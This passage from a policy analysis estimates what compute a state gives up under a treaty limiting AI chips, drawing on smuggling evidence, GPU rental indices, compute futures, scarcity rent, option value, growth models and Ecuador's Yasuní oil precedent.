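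The evidence often consists of discrepancies. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Comparing such records is the closest equivalent to air sampling for compute. C4ADS (2026), which searches public records for illicit trade, says its findings almost certainly understate how much smugglers divert.

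Undeclared chips let a state keep more than its quota:

*Actual forgone compute = baseline − (quota + undeclared compute)*

Suppose negotiators accept 2 million H100-equivalents as China's past stock and set a quota of 1.6 million. If China hides 660,000, inspectors will find 1.34 million and conclude that it has more than complied. China could then buy another 260,000 and still collect payment for giving up 400,000 a year, even though it would have more compute than before the agreement.

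The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips by combining sales records with searches for large data centres. Smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. At that proportion, investigators would have to find at least half of the smuggled chips to reach 98.5 per cent, even if they found all the others. The treaty text on the book's website gives each government 120 days to find and register its own clusters, which would work only if the government wanted to find them.

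Payments could lead some owners to register smuggled chips. If China received as much for switching off a smuggled chip as a legal one, owners who had paid black-market prices would have a reason to register theirs. The United States would then be paying for chips it had tried to keep out of China. If it refused to pay for them, the owners would do better to keep them hidden and running.

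## What market prices say forgone compute is worth

Companies rent AI chips to one another by the hour, which gives negotiators a starting price for forgone compute. At 2026 prices, a million H100-equivalents would rent for roughly $20 billion to $30 billion a year. A state that never bought the chips loses much less than that, because it keeps the money it would have spent to buy and run them.

### Spot, on-demand and contract prices

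Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), so the industry quotes rental prices in dollars per GPU-hour. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, rent out GPUs along with other kinds of computing. Neoclouds are smaller companies that specialise in GPUs.

Spot capacity is whatever a provider has spare, and the provider can take it back at short notice. On-demand capacity has a posted price, and customers can stop paying whenever they like. Providers seldom change the posted price, so the first sign of rising demand is that the chips sell out, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent. A posted price is of little use to negotiators when nobody can rent at it, and in early 2026 SemiAnalysis found no on-demand capacity left for any type of GPU.

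Most compute rental takes place under privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The large AI developers rent whole clusters for four or five years, often of 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts is enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips.

### What goes into a price index

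Two governments would need a published index for their payment formula, since they could not see most private contracts. SemiAnalysis publishes two. For its one-year H100 price, it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and reports the range of the middle half of prices, which was $2.10 to $2.70 in April. Its other index is an hourly average across providers. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* limits each provider to one price an hour, gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds, and excludes implausible jumps. For the H100, the average also includes the survey results.

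Silicon Data, a start-up, gathers prices from hyperscalers, other clouds, data centres and private deals and converts them to a standard hourly rate, as 杨 reports in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. Ornn, another data company, publishes a settled hourly price for each type of GPU.

The indices can differ widely. In early December a B200 cost $8.92 an hour by Ornn's measure and $6.62 by SemiAnalysis's, according to Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Advertised prices are higher than what customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, but an index of transactions at neoclouds was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

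### A futures market that has not opened

A futures contract fixes a price now for a later month. If traders bought and sold futures on compute, negotiators would have a forecast of rents from people with money at stake. Neither government could easily dismiss that forecast as the other side's estimate.

In August 2026 the exchange company CME announced futures on H100 and B200 rents, to start on 5 October if the regulator did not object. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and traders can deal up to three years ahead (CME Group, *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts*, 2026). The contracts settle in cash, with no compute delivered. If a trader buys at $2.50 an hour and the contract settles at $3.00, the trader receives 50 cents for each of the 730 hours, or $365. The settlement price comes from Silicon Data's indices, which cover on-demand rents at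 neoclouds but not at hyperscalers (CME Group, *The new currency for the AI economy*).

Trading did not begin in October. Campbell, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) would not approve it in time. On 4 November CME agreed to a second delay, of 60 days, on condition that no rival exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. Trading can now start in early 2027 at the earliest, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

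The regulator's doubts would apply equally to a treaty that used the same indices. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that companies mostly settle prices in private, that a few dominant firms may be able to influence them, and that rents vary by region and contract type. The head of the start-up Compute Desk warned the CFTC that traders could manipulate an index of short-term rents cheaply, because so few deals go into it. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, pointed out that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand.

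If a treaty paid the market rent on a million H100-equivalents, an increase of ten cents an hour in the index would add $876 million a year to the payment. Both governments would have a strong motive to interfere with the index, and both have large companies that rent chips.

Even an unmanipulated futures market would be of limited use. Prices that extend three years ahead would leave the last seven years of a ten-year quota without a forecast. To hedge against changes in the rent on a million chips, a government would also need 12 million contracts for each year, a large volume for a new market.

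### The gross rent on a million chips

A year has 8,760 hours, so the calculation for a million H100s is:

*Gross rent = 1,000,000 × 8,760 × price per hour*

At March's one-year rate of $2.35, this comes to $20.6 billion. At the rate five months earlier, $1.70, it would have been $14.9 billion. October's transaction price of $2.74 gives $24.0 billion, about 35 times the $695 million that the ozone fund has for three years. The median advertised price gives $30.9 billion.

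These calculations assume that a customer pays for every hour of the year. They also take a price set in a small part of the market and apply it to a very large number of chips. The CFTC cites a working paper by the economist Federico Bandi that values all the AI compute installed by the end of 2025 this way, at $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4 to 4 per cent of American output. Divided among the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford estimates, that is $2.87 to $8.68 an hour for each. The low end is close to what customers were paying in October. Because the high end is three times the low end, negotiators would still have most of the amount to argue over.

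### From gross rent to scarcity rent

Under the ozone fund's rules, the savings have to come off the gross rent. What a state loses on a chip it never buys is the scarcity rent, the income left over after all the costs of owning and running it:

*Scarcity rent = gross rent − depreciation − interest − running costs*

Depreciation is the value a chip loses each year as it wears out and better ones appear. Interest is what the owner could have earned by investing the purchase price elsewhere.

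A buyer in late 2026 would probably choose B200s over H100s, and 400,000 B200s provide about a million H100-equivalents. According to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), cloud companies recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months at December's rents. A chip working constantly for nine months earns about $43,000 at SemiAnalysis's rental price and $59,000 at Ornn's, so $50,000 is a reasonable guess at its purchase price. SemiAnalysis's figures for large clusters imply that each chip uses about 2.1 kilowatts, or $1,800 of electricity a year at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. With an allowance for the building, staff and repairs, running a B200 might cost $7,000 a year. For an H100, the table uses a purchase price of $31,000 and running costs of $4,400 a year. It spreads the purchase price over four years and charges 10 per cent interest for the first year. The amounts are in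 billions of dollars and cover a million H100-equivalents in that first year.

| Chip and hourly rent | Gross rent | Depreciation and interest | Running costs | Scarcity rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.35 (one-year contract, March) | 20.6 | 10.9 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| B200 at $3.68 (SemiAnalysis, April) | 12.9 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| B200 at $6.62 (SemiAnalysis, December) | 23.2 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
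| B200 at $8.92 (Ornn, December) | 31.3 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 21.5 |

The correction removes about three-quarters of the gross rent for the H100 but less than half for the B200 in December, because rents had risen far above costs. Even the smallest scarcity rent in the table is more than four times the ozone fund's three-year budget.

The scarcity rent is much less stable than the rental price. Between April and December, SemiAnalysis's rental price for a B200 rose by 80 per cent, but the scarcity rent more than quadrupled because the costs stayed the same. If the rental price fell to about $2.80 an hour, a B200's owner would only just cover the costs, and a state that had not bought any would have lost nothing. If customers rented the chips for only four-fifths of the year at $6.62 an hour, the scarcity rent would fall from $13.4 billion to $8.8 billion.

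How long a chip stays useful is also in dispute. Until late 2025, financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years, because they expected newer chips to make old ones nearly worthless. SemiAnalysis then found customers renewing two- and three-year-old H100 contracts at the original price, some of them until 2028. In *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026), Ornn argues that freely available AI models, which run well on older chips, keep those chips in use for longer than the usual accounts assume. The scarcity rent on a million H100s at $2.35 an hour is $2.8 billion a year if the chips last three years and $7.9 billion if they last six, so a state seeking payment would favour the longer estimate.

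These results make China's claims in the earlier three-year example much larger, because that example used an arbitrary $1,000 per H100-equivalent-year. SemiAnalysis's two B200 results are $3,100 and $13,400 for the same unit. At those values, the claim based on past stock rises from $1.2 billion to between $3.7 billion and $16 billion, and the claim based on trend growth becomes $101 billion to $437 billion. But the trend baseline assumes that compute more than doubles every year, and rents might not stay so far above costs if that much new capacity arrived. A state should not be able to base its claim on both a rapid increase in chip supply and the high rents of a shortage.

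### Who receives the scarcity rent

Chip owners keep only part of the $13.4 billion in the table. SemiAnalysis estimates that a neocloud with a five-year contract typically locks in a yearly return in the teens. If the return is 15 per cent and the cost of capital is 10 per cent, the owner of a $50,000 chip earns about $2,500 a year above its cost of capital, or $1 billion a year on 400,000 chips. The AI developer renting the chips gets most of the rest, because its contract price is below the current rental price.

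When both companies are in the same country, a payment to the state can cover both losses. But if a quota ended a Chinese company's contract for chips in Malaysia, China might lose more than Malaysia would.

When a state forgoes chips, the purchase price it saves is lost income for a company in another state, usually Nvidia. Сизов reports that investment bank researchers forecast that new American limits on Chinese use of advanced chips could cut Nvidia's sales by as much as $66 billion in 2027. Nvidia could sell many of those chips to other buyers during a shortage, but not under a worldwide quota. The United States might therefore give up more profit on chips that other countries never bought than it would pay those countries in compensation.

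### Switching off chips that already exist

Switching off chips that a company already owns saves only the running costs. At a rent of $2.35 an hour per chip, the owner of a million H100s would lose $20.6 billion a year in rent and save at most $4.4 billion, a net loss of $16.2 billion. That is three times what it would lose by forgoing chips it had not yet bought. Over three years, discounted at 10 per cent, the net loss comes to about $40 billion if rents hold steady. It could be somewhat higher, because the owner may have to keep paying for an empty building.

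The compensation would be smaller if the agreement let the owner sell the chips to a country still below its quota. In a shortage, a buyer might pay nearly as much as the owner would have earned by keeping them, leaving little to compensate. But the chips would keep running elsewhere. If the aim was to reduce the world's total compute, inspectors would have to make sure that the buying country's quota already allowed for them.

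The difference between $16.2 billion and $5.3 billion gives states another reason, besides a larger baseline, to buy chips before an agreement takes effect. The extra $10.9 billion only reimburses the owner for money already spent, so an honest buyer gains nothing from it. But it removes the risk of buying at the wrong moment, so a company that knows it will recover the cost of its chips has little reason to wait.

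### What a limit would do to rents

All these prices come from a market without a compute quota. A quota could raise rents by making chips scarcer, or lower them by excluding some customers.

A small test of the second effect took place in November 2026, when the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The chief executive of General Compute, a neocloud, estimated that perhaps one gigawatt of computing capacity would return to the market. At 2.1 kilowatts per chip, one gigawatt would power about 480,000 of the newest chips. These are equivalent to more than a million H100s, the same scale as the example above. Ornn recorded a small, one-off fall in on-demand prices, and Silicon Data found no sign of weaker demand.

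SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut its price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But Anthropic was returning chips at the same time, so the new rules cannot explain the whole drop. The market seems able to absorb a change of a million H100-equivalents without much trouble, so current rents may be a fair guide to a cut of that size, but they would be a very poor guide to a cut of half the world's compute.

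Suppose that every state halves its compute and the rent for an H100 doubles from $2.35 to $4.70 an hour. A state that had 2 million H100s used to earn $41.2 billion a year from them. It now earns the same amount from the million it has left, and its chip owners are better off because their running costs are lower, much as oil producers can be when they all pump less. A payment at the old price would still give the state $20.6 billion a year for the million it gave up, and a payment at the new price would give it $41.2 billion.

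In this example, customers lose because they pay the same total for half as much compute. Rents could rise this sharply. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools are worth five to ten times what they cost to use, so prices could rise a long way before customers stopped using them. That estimate comes from an enthusiastic customer whose business includes arranging rentals, but demand did hold up as rents climbed in 2026. The losses to customers and the rest of the economy need a separate estimate because chip owners' accounts do not include them.

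### Rents, tokens and better chips

The cost of renting a given chip usually falls as better ones arrive. SemiAnalysis's average hourly price for an H100 was $6.62 in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. But one-year rents rose by almost 40 per cent in five months, when many people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as the B200 spread. If negotiators had fixed a payment in October 2025, the recipient would have started asking for more by the spring.

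An agreement could instead base payments on what chips produce. AI companies charge for the text their models process by the token, a piece of a word, and the CFTC asked whether futures should be based on tokens rather than GPU-hours. In 2026 the choice would have determined whether a payment rose or fell. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose that year while token prices fell. More efficient models and chips can produce more tokens in an hour, so an hour of compute may become more valuable even as each token sells for less. If a state were paid by the token, someone would have to estimate how many tokens the chips it went without would have produced.

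Supply could also catch up with demand. 中财网 reports concern that manufacturers may deliver more chips than data centres can install. Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers, which may let them buy chips that lenders would not otherwise have financed. If a state agreed to a fixed yearly payment just before a glut, it would receive more than its forgone compute was worth. The payer could protect itself by linking the payment to an index each year, but it would bear the risk that rents rose.

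### Clusters that nobody rents out

Most of the large clusters starting up in 2026 are for the AI companies that will use them, according to SemiAnalysis. Their capacity never reaches an on-demand market. CME's contracts would settle on a narrow part of what remains, the hourly rents at neoclouds. An index of those short-term rents is only a loose guide to the value of the world's compute.

The rental price still suggests a minimum value for the clusters outside the market. A company that keeps a chip when it could rent it out for $6.62 an hour presumably expects to gain at least that much from using it. The gain could be far higher, because a developer might need 100,000 connected chips to train a model at all, and 100,000 separate chips in different countries would be no substitute. The first chip a state gives up may therefore be worth about the market rent, but the chip whose loss takes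 a cluster below a useful size could be worth much more.

The argument is weaker for government clusters. A ministry that uses a computer for weather forecasts or weapons research has not compared the benefit with a rental offer, and it might refuse to rent the machine out at any price.

### Smugglers' premiums and Washington's 25 per cent

Black-market prices in China are some direct evidence of what buyers will pay when they cannot get chips legally. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese dealers were selling servers with eight smuggled B200s for about 50 per cent more than similar servers cost in the United States. On a $50,000 chip, that premium would be $25,000. For 400,000 chips, it would total $10 billion, or $2.5 billion a year over four years, on top of what an owner elsewhere would have paid for the same compute.

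A buyer who pays that premium must expect to get more than $75,000 of value from the chip, and would probably get even more from a legal one, which would have a warranty and no risk of seizure. But these are the buyers willing to pay the most. Epoch AI estimated that only 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, and a further million would have had to go to customers who had been unwilling to pay the dealers' prices. Chinese companies also had less need of the black market while they could still rent chips in south-east Asia. The premium that dealers could charge after November 2026 would be better evidence of what Chinese firms lose when both routes close.

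The premium exists because of American export controls. If a treaty payment included it, tighter enforcement would raise the amount the United States had to pay for each chip that China gave up. This would partly offset the advantage that the United States would gain by reducing China's baseline.

The American government's 25 per cent share of H200 sales to China is hard to read as another price for access to compute, because nobody outside the deals can tell whether Nvidia or the buyers bore the cost. On the $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold in one quarter of 2026, the share would be $600 million. If an H200 sold for $30,000 both before and after the rule, Nvidia gave up $7,500 of its profit on each chip. If Nvidia raised the price to $40,000, it could hand over $10,000 and still keep $30,000, so the buyer would bear the whole charge.

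Only the second case would show that Chinese customers valued the chips above the old price. The sales prove only that Nvidia's profit and the buyers' gain together were worth at least a quarter of what the buyers paid. Chinese officials restricted imports that their own companies were ready to pay for. They evidently cared about something besides the income from the chips, such as protecting domestic chipmakers, and no rental index could have measured its value.

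## The economic value of being able to use compute later

A chip's rental price shows what it can earn today, but a state that accepts a compute quota also gives up the chance to buy chips later if they turn out to be worth far more. That chance can be worth billions of dollars even when buying the chips now would lose money. Its value depends on how likely chips are to become that valuable, and the two sides of a negotiation would have reasons to disagree about that.

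### The right to wait

Economists call the value of such a chance option value, and they arrived at it from two directions. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of unspoilt land. Nobody can undo the development, but a government that waits may learn what the land is worth in its natural state, and it can still build later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later wrote about companies that have to decide whether to build a factory. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two versions are mathematically equivalent:

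*Option value = expected result of choosing after learning more − expected result of the best choice now*

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a firm that builds now can expect to gain $300 in today's money, after costs. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it can expect $386. Waiting loses the firm a year's sales but avoids the loss it would make if it built and the price fell. The ability to wait is therefore worth $86.

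The firm gains $86 by waiting only because it could not recover its $800 after building and will know the price in a year. If it had to build now or never, it would have no option to wait and would build now. Fisher makes the same point about land, arguing that a government gains nothing by postponing a decision if it will learn nothing in the meantime.

### An option on $30 billion of chips

Suppose a state could buy a stock of chips for $30 billion. In two years their use will turn out to be worth either $100 billion, with a probability of 0.2, or $10 billion. The state can commit to the purchase now or wait until it knows:

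*Committing now = 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 − 30 = −2*

*Waiting = 0.2 × (100 − 30) + 0.8 × 0 = 14*

Committing to buy the chips now loses $2 billion on average. The right to wait is worth $14 billion, because the state would buy only in the good case, where it would gain $70 billion. A valuer who looked only at the expected income from the chips would miss this and conclude that a state forbidden to buy them had lost nothing. These figures leave out interest. At 10 per cent a year, $14 billion in two years is worth $11.6 billion today.

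If the probability of the good outcome is 0.4, the right is worth $28 billion, and each additional percentage point adds $700 million. At a probability of 0.4, committing now would earn $16 billion on average, so the flexibility to wait accounts for only $12 billion of the right's value. A state under a permanent quota would still lose the full $28 billion, because it couldn't buy now or later.

The spread between the outcomes matters as much as their average. If using the chips had a 20% chance of being worth $60 billion and an 80% chance of being worth $20 billion, the average would still be $28 billion, but the right to wait would be worth only $6 billion. States would therefore have the largest claims for the uses of compute whose value they were least sure of.

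The example favors the state by assuming that the chips will still cost $30 billion in two years. If AI proved that valuable, other buyers would want chips too, which could push up the price. If the chips cost $60 billion in the good case, the right would be worth $8 billion instead of $14 billion. In a shortage like the one in 2026, a state that waited might not be able to buy chips at all.

No audit could settle whether the probability is 0.2 or 0.4, and $14 billion would depend on the answer. The recipient would argue for the higher number and the payer for the lower, and both might have to contradict themselves. A payer that wants a limit because AI may soon become very powerful would have to argue that more chips probably wouldn't be worth much, while a recipient that had dismissed such fears as exaggerated would have to argue that they probably would be. A state with a strong secret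 programme might also know more about its chances than it was willing to reveal.

Market prices can sometimes replace such guesses. Pindyck shows how to value an investment option by combining it with trades in the product, or in something whose price moves with the product's. Compute futures might eventually help value a two-year option, but a forecast of chip rents would leave out the value of a discovery that only the chips' user would profit from.

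The governments could instead wait to see what happens, with the payer owing $70 billion if the good outcome occurred and nothing if it didn't. They would then not need to agree on a probability. But a worldwide limit might prevent anyone from finding out what the extra chips could have done.

### How long the opportunity lasts

In this example, a limit that ended after two years would cost the state nothing, because the state would not have bought the chips before then anyway, while a permanent limit would cost it the full $14 billion. For limits in between, the cost depends on whether the opportunity still exists when the limit ends.

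Suppose that in the good outcome the chips would earn $20 billion a year for five years, until competitors took the market. The state can still buy them for $30 billion when the limit ends, but it earns money only in what remains of the five years. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

| Limit ends after | Gain left in the good outcome | Value of the right to buy | Cost of the limit |
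|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 70 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 years | 50 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 years | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 years | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 years | 0 | 0 | 14 |

After six years only $20 billion of income would remain, so the state would not buy the chips. Even if negotiators called this limit temporary, it would have destroyed the option. If new uses for compute kept appearing instead, the state would lose some years of income and then start again, probably with better chips than it could have bought earlier.

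How much a state loses by waiting also depends on who else has to wait. Pindyck notes that a firm may be unable to delay when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. A state that stopped buying chips while its rivals continued would be in a similar position. If the limit bound every state, more of the opportunity would probably remain, and each state would have a smaller claim to compensation. A state paid for a five-year limit would also have reason to ask for more money if the other members later voted to extend it.

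### Gains that chip owners do not keep

The $100 billion in the example has to include everything the country would gain, and the chips' owner might receive only part of that. A company that rents compute to design engines may save far more than it pays for the compute, and its customers may get cheaper engines. If researchers use the chips to discover a drug, patients benefit, and other researchers can build on the discovery without paying for the compute.

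Nobody knows how large these gains are compared with the owners' income. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says economists need data on the share of AI's economic value that AI companies capture. It also finds little direct evidence of how much a given improvement in AI raises a country's output, so for now economists have to rely on models.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, offers the most direct link between compute and output. The model describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. It also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. Eventually computers do all the work that growth depends on, and total output becomes:

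*Output = A × (compute + the compute needed to replace people's work) + output of tasks left to people*

*A* is the output that one unit of compute produces. The amount of human work is fixed, so in the long run output grows at the same rate as compute. On these assumptions, if a quota stopped a country's compute from growing, its output would eventually stop growing too.

The same model gives a reason not to add a productivity payment to the rent. In its competitive market, the owner of a unit of compute earns *A*, which is everything the unit produces. The rent would already measure the loss, and a further payment would count it twice. Research is a possible exception. When Restrepo lets AGI do scientific work as well, the growth of compute determines how fast technology improves, and discoveries can benefit people who own no chips. (Restrepo has advised the AI company Anthropic on economics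 since May 2025.)

In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can keep driving growth in this way. Scarce materials such as rare earths could limit an economy's growth however much AI it had. Each increase in compute also tends to improve AI by less than the one before. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors was rising by 48 per cent a year around 2000 but by only 8 per cent a year by 2013, though AI chips have kept improving for longer. If returns to compute diminish, the last chips a state gives up are worth much less than the average chip it keeps.

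Physical work is another limit. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model to tasks such as moving and handling objects, which may take far more computation than reasoning does. If these tasks need enough compute, people will keep doing them for a long time, and indefinitely if a quota or anything else caps the supply of compute.

Forecasts of AI's total effect on output differ greatly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several, including a low estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, a higher one by Goldman Sachs, and the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion of 30 per cent growth a year. The table applies them to an imaginary $10 trillion economy that would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, with the fast growth rates lasting ten years.

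| Forecast | Effect of AI | Extra yearly output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, midpoint | 1.25% in total | $0.15 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% in total | $0.85 trillion |
| Fast-growth scenario | growth of 18% a year | $40 trillion |
| Aschenbrenner | growth of 30% a year | $126 trillion |

The highest figure is more than 800 times the lowest. Acemoglu estimates how many tasks AI can affect and how much it saves on each, so his result depends on the savings measured so far. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with AI models of different strengths. Each year of progress in the best models cut the time for a task by 8 per cent. Ten years at that rate would more than halve the time and raise output by much more than Acemoglu estimates, assuming that the economy's mix of tasks stays the same.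 *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) calls existing estimates generally conservative, because they rely on historical data in which AI mostly counts as ordinary information technology.

There are also serious arguments for caution. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, hold back the whole economy even after AI has taken over much of the other work. It also describes a newer model in which growth can still accelerate without limit if automation spreads fast enough. Evidence from the past few years cannot yet rule out either result.

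These forecasts cover AI as a whole, but a state under a quota would keep some of its compute. If it gave up a quarter of its chips and lost a quarter of the gain, it would lose about $38 billion a year on Acemoglu's estimate and $213 billion on Goldman Sachs's. It would probably lose less, because it could reserve its remaining chips for the most valuable uses and buy AI services from abroad, though a worldwide limit would make those services scarcer. Other countries would bear some of the loss, because they would have used the same discoveries, and the state could hardly claim payment for that part.

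### Deducting what the state gains

The ozone fund subtracts a factory's savings from its grant. Under UNEP's list, the committee should also consider benefits "at both the strategic and project levels". On a broad reading, that could cover anything a country gains from an agreement, including a safer world.

Those gains could be very large under a compute agreement. If advanced AI could cause a disaster, every state becomes safer when the others slow down. Each state might also save money on power stations, chipmaker subsidies and research programmes that it needed only to keep up with a rival. The price of the chips should not be counted again, because the $14 billion already allows for it.

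Suppose a state with a $10 trillion economy claims that $14 billion, but also believes the agreement makes a disaster costing a full year's output 0.14 percentage points less likely. The expected benefit is also $14 billion, which reduces the payment to zero. People who propose compute limits generally fear something much worse than the loss of a year's output. By this reasoning, only a state that doubted the danger would be owed anything.

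Option value strengthens the argument for a deduction. Arrow and Fisher developed the concept partly as a reason to leave land undeveloped, because development is irreversible. If a dangerous AI system would be just as hard to reverse, a state that waits keeps the choice of never building one. It would be inconsistent to charge the payer for the state's lost chance to buy chips without deducting the value of the choice it kept.

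One reply is that the ozone fund never interpreted its rule so broadly. When it calculates a grant, it does not account for the skin cancers that a country avoids.

The fund's basic comparison also supports a smaller deduction. A state outside the agreement would still be safer because of other states' limits, so that part of the benefit does not come from its own compliance. If nine-tenths of the fall in risk came from the others, only $1.4 billion of the $14 billion would be deducted, and the payment would be $12.6 billion. This argument is weaker for the United States or China, since the agreement would probably collapse if either stayed out, and the whole benefit would then depend on that state's decision. The states that mattered most to the agreement would therefore have the weakest claims to payment under the formula, even though they would have the most bargaining power.

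A full deduction would also encourage governments to play down the danger of AI, because a government that admitted to fearing it would receive less money. Playing down the danger could make other governments less willing to accept limits. Negotiators would probably do better to deduct savings that an auditor can find in a state's budget and leave out the value of shared safety.

### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

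Ecuador made a simpler deduction when it offered to give up a resource for money. In 2007 President Rafael Correa told the United Nations that the country would leave 846 million barrels of oil, a fifth of its reserves, under the Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. The plan became known as the Yasuní-ITT Initiative, after the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini oil fields. Correa asked other countries for $3.6 billion, half of what the government expected to lose, and Ecuador would contribute the other half itself. Donors would have 13 years to pay, according to *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador*, a summary from the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity.

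The sum came from a calculation much like the one for a closed chemical plant. *Sell the oil deposits!* (Bucaram, Fernandez and Grijalva, 2016) traces it to an assumed output of 36 million barrels a year for 25 years. Each barrel would sell for $32 and cost $12 to produce, which gives a profit of $720 million a year. Discounted at 9 per cent, these profits are worth roughly the $7.2 billion that the plan's designers reported.

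But oil already sold for about $72 a barrel in 2007. A later submission by Ecuador, in UNFCCC's *Views on the evaluation of various approaches in enhancing the cost-effectiveness* (2011), reached almost the same total, $7.25 billion, using an oil price of $76.38 and a 6 per cent discount rate. Within five months the oil price had risen to $86.40, which raised the estimate to $8.6 billion. Ecuador still asked for $3.6 billion. It could also have based its request on what the rest of the world would gain. The same submission valued the carbon dioxide that would stay in the ground at $8.07 billion.

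Bucaram and colleagues recalculated the oil revenue as of August 2013 and got between $6.9 billion and $16.1 billion. They estimated a 0.044 per cent chance that $3.6 billion would have covered it, and conclude that the government would always have had a reason to drill. That is a little unfair to Ecuador, which had volunteered to bear half of the loss. But at their middle estimate of $10.5 billion, it would have borne about two-thirds.

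Ecuador promised to leave the oil in the ground indefinitely, but the terms let it change its mind cheaply. Larger donors received certificates that entitled them to a refund, without interest, if the government ever drilled. The option to drill became more valuable as the oil price rose, but the terms did not raise the donors' payments to match.

Donors paid little in any case. By 2013 they had pledged $336 million but delivered $13.3 million, or 0.37 per cent of the target, according to Bucaram and colleagues. The UN trust fund had received $10.2 million. Italy had promised it $44 million and paid $3.9 million. Gudrun Kopp, a German development official, warned that paying into such a fund could set an expensive precedent, much as American officials had said about the ozone fund in 1990. Germany later offered $47 million for work in the park, outside the trust fund. By the end of 2014 the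 trust fund had refunded $8.6 million and transferred nothing to projects, according to its accounts, UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window*.

Correa ended the plan in August 2013. In a televised speech reported by PBS (2013), he said, "We weren't asking for charity." The campaign group Amazon Watch also blamed his government, which had set eleven deadlines, gone through five negotiating teams and kept talking about a "Plan B" to drill. The government had also defaulted on some of its foreign debt in 2008, which hurt its reputation for keeping promises.

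Donors had other reasons to hesitate. Buyers could get the same amount of oil elsewhere, so the effect on the climate was uncertain. Bucaram and colleagues report that the economist Bård Harstad likened the offer to holding the park for ransom. A state that threatened to buy more chips unless others paid it would face the same accusation. The plan ended for lack of money, but full payment would not have removed Ecuador's growing incentive to drill.

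Bucaram and colleagues propose that donors buy or lease the right to extract the oil, at a price linked to the oil market. Ecuador would then receive more when oil prices rose, and it could not drill without taking back rights it had sold or leased. Negotiators could link a compute payment to chip rents in the same way, but donors would have no equivalent of the rights to oil in a fixed location, because a state cannot hand over its ability to buy chips that nobody has made yet.

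In 2023 almost 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in the ITT oil fields without any payment from abroad, according to Morales (2024), in *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*. A year later the government closed the first of 247 wells. La República's *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero* (2026) reports that the Waorani, an indigenous people of the region, were still demanding a faster closure in August 2026. The following month a blown fuse shut down 161 wells that were still running (Silva, 2026, *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block*). The government may have been slow partly because the voters had told it to give up the income without compensation.

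## Why military value resists a money price

Military strength is relative. A hundred missile interceptors may be plenty against fifty missiles but nearly useless against a thousand. By contrast, a refrigerator keeps food cold whatever the neighbours own, and a chip earns rent whether or not a rival country has more chips. If armies come to depend on AI to find targets, break into networks or design weapons, a state will care more about how much compute its rivals have than about how much it has itself. Rents and option values don't measure how a state's compute compares with its rivals'.

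### Paid in full and still weaker

In the earlier example, two states accept quotas of 8 million and 2 million H100-equivalents. A very crude assumption is that each state's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of their combined compute.

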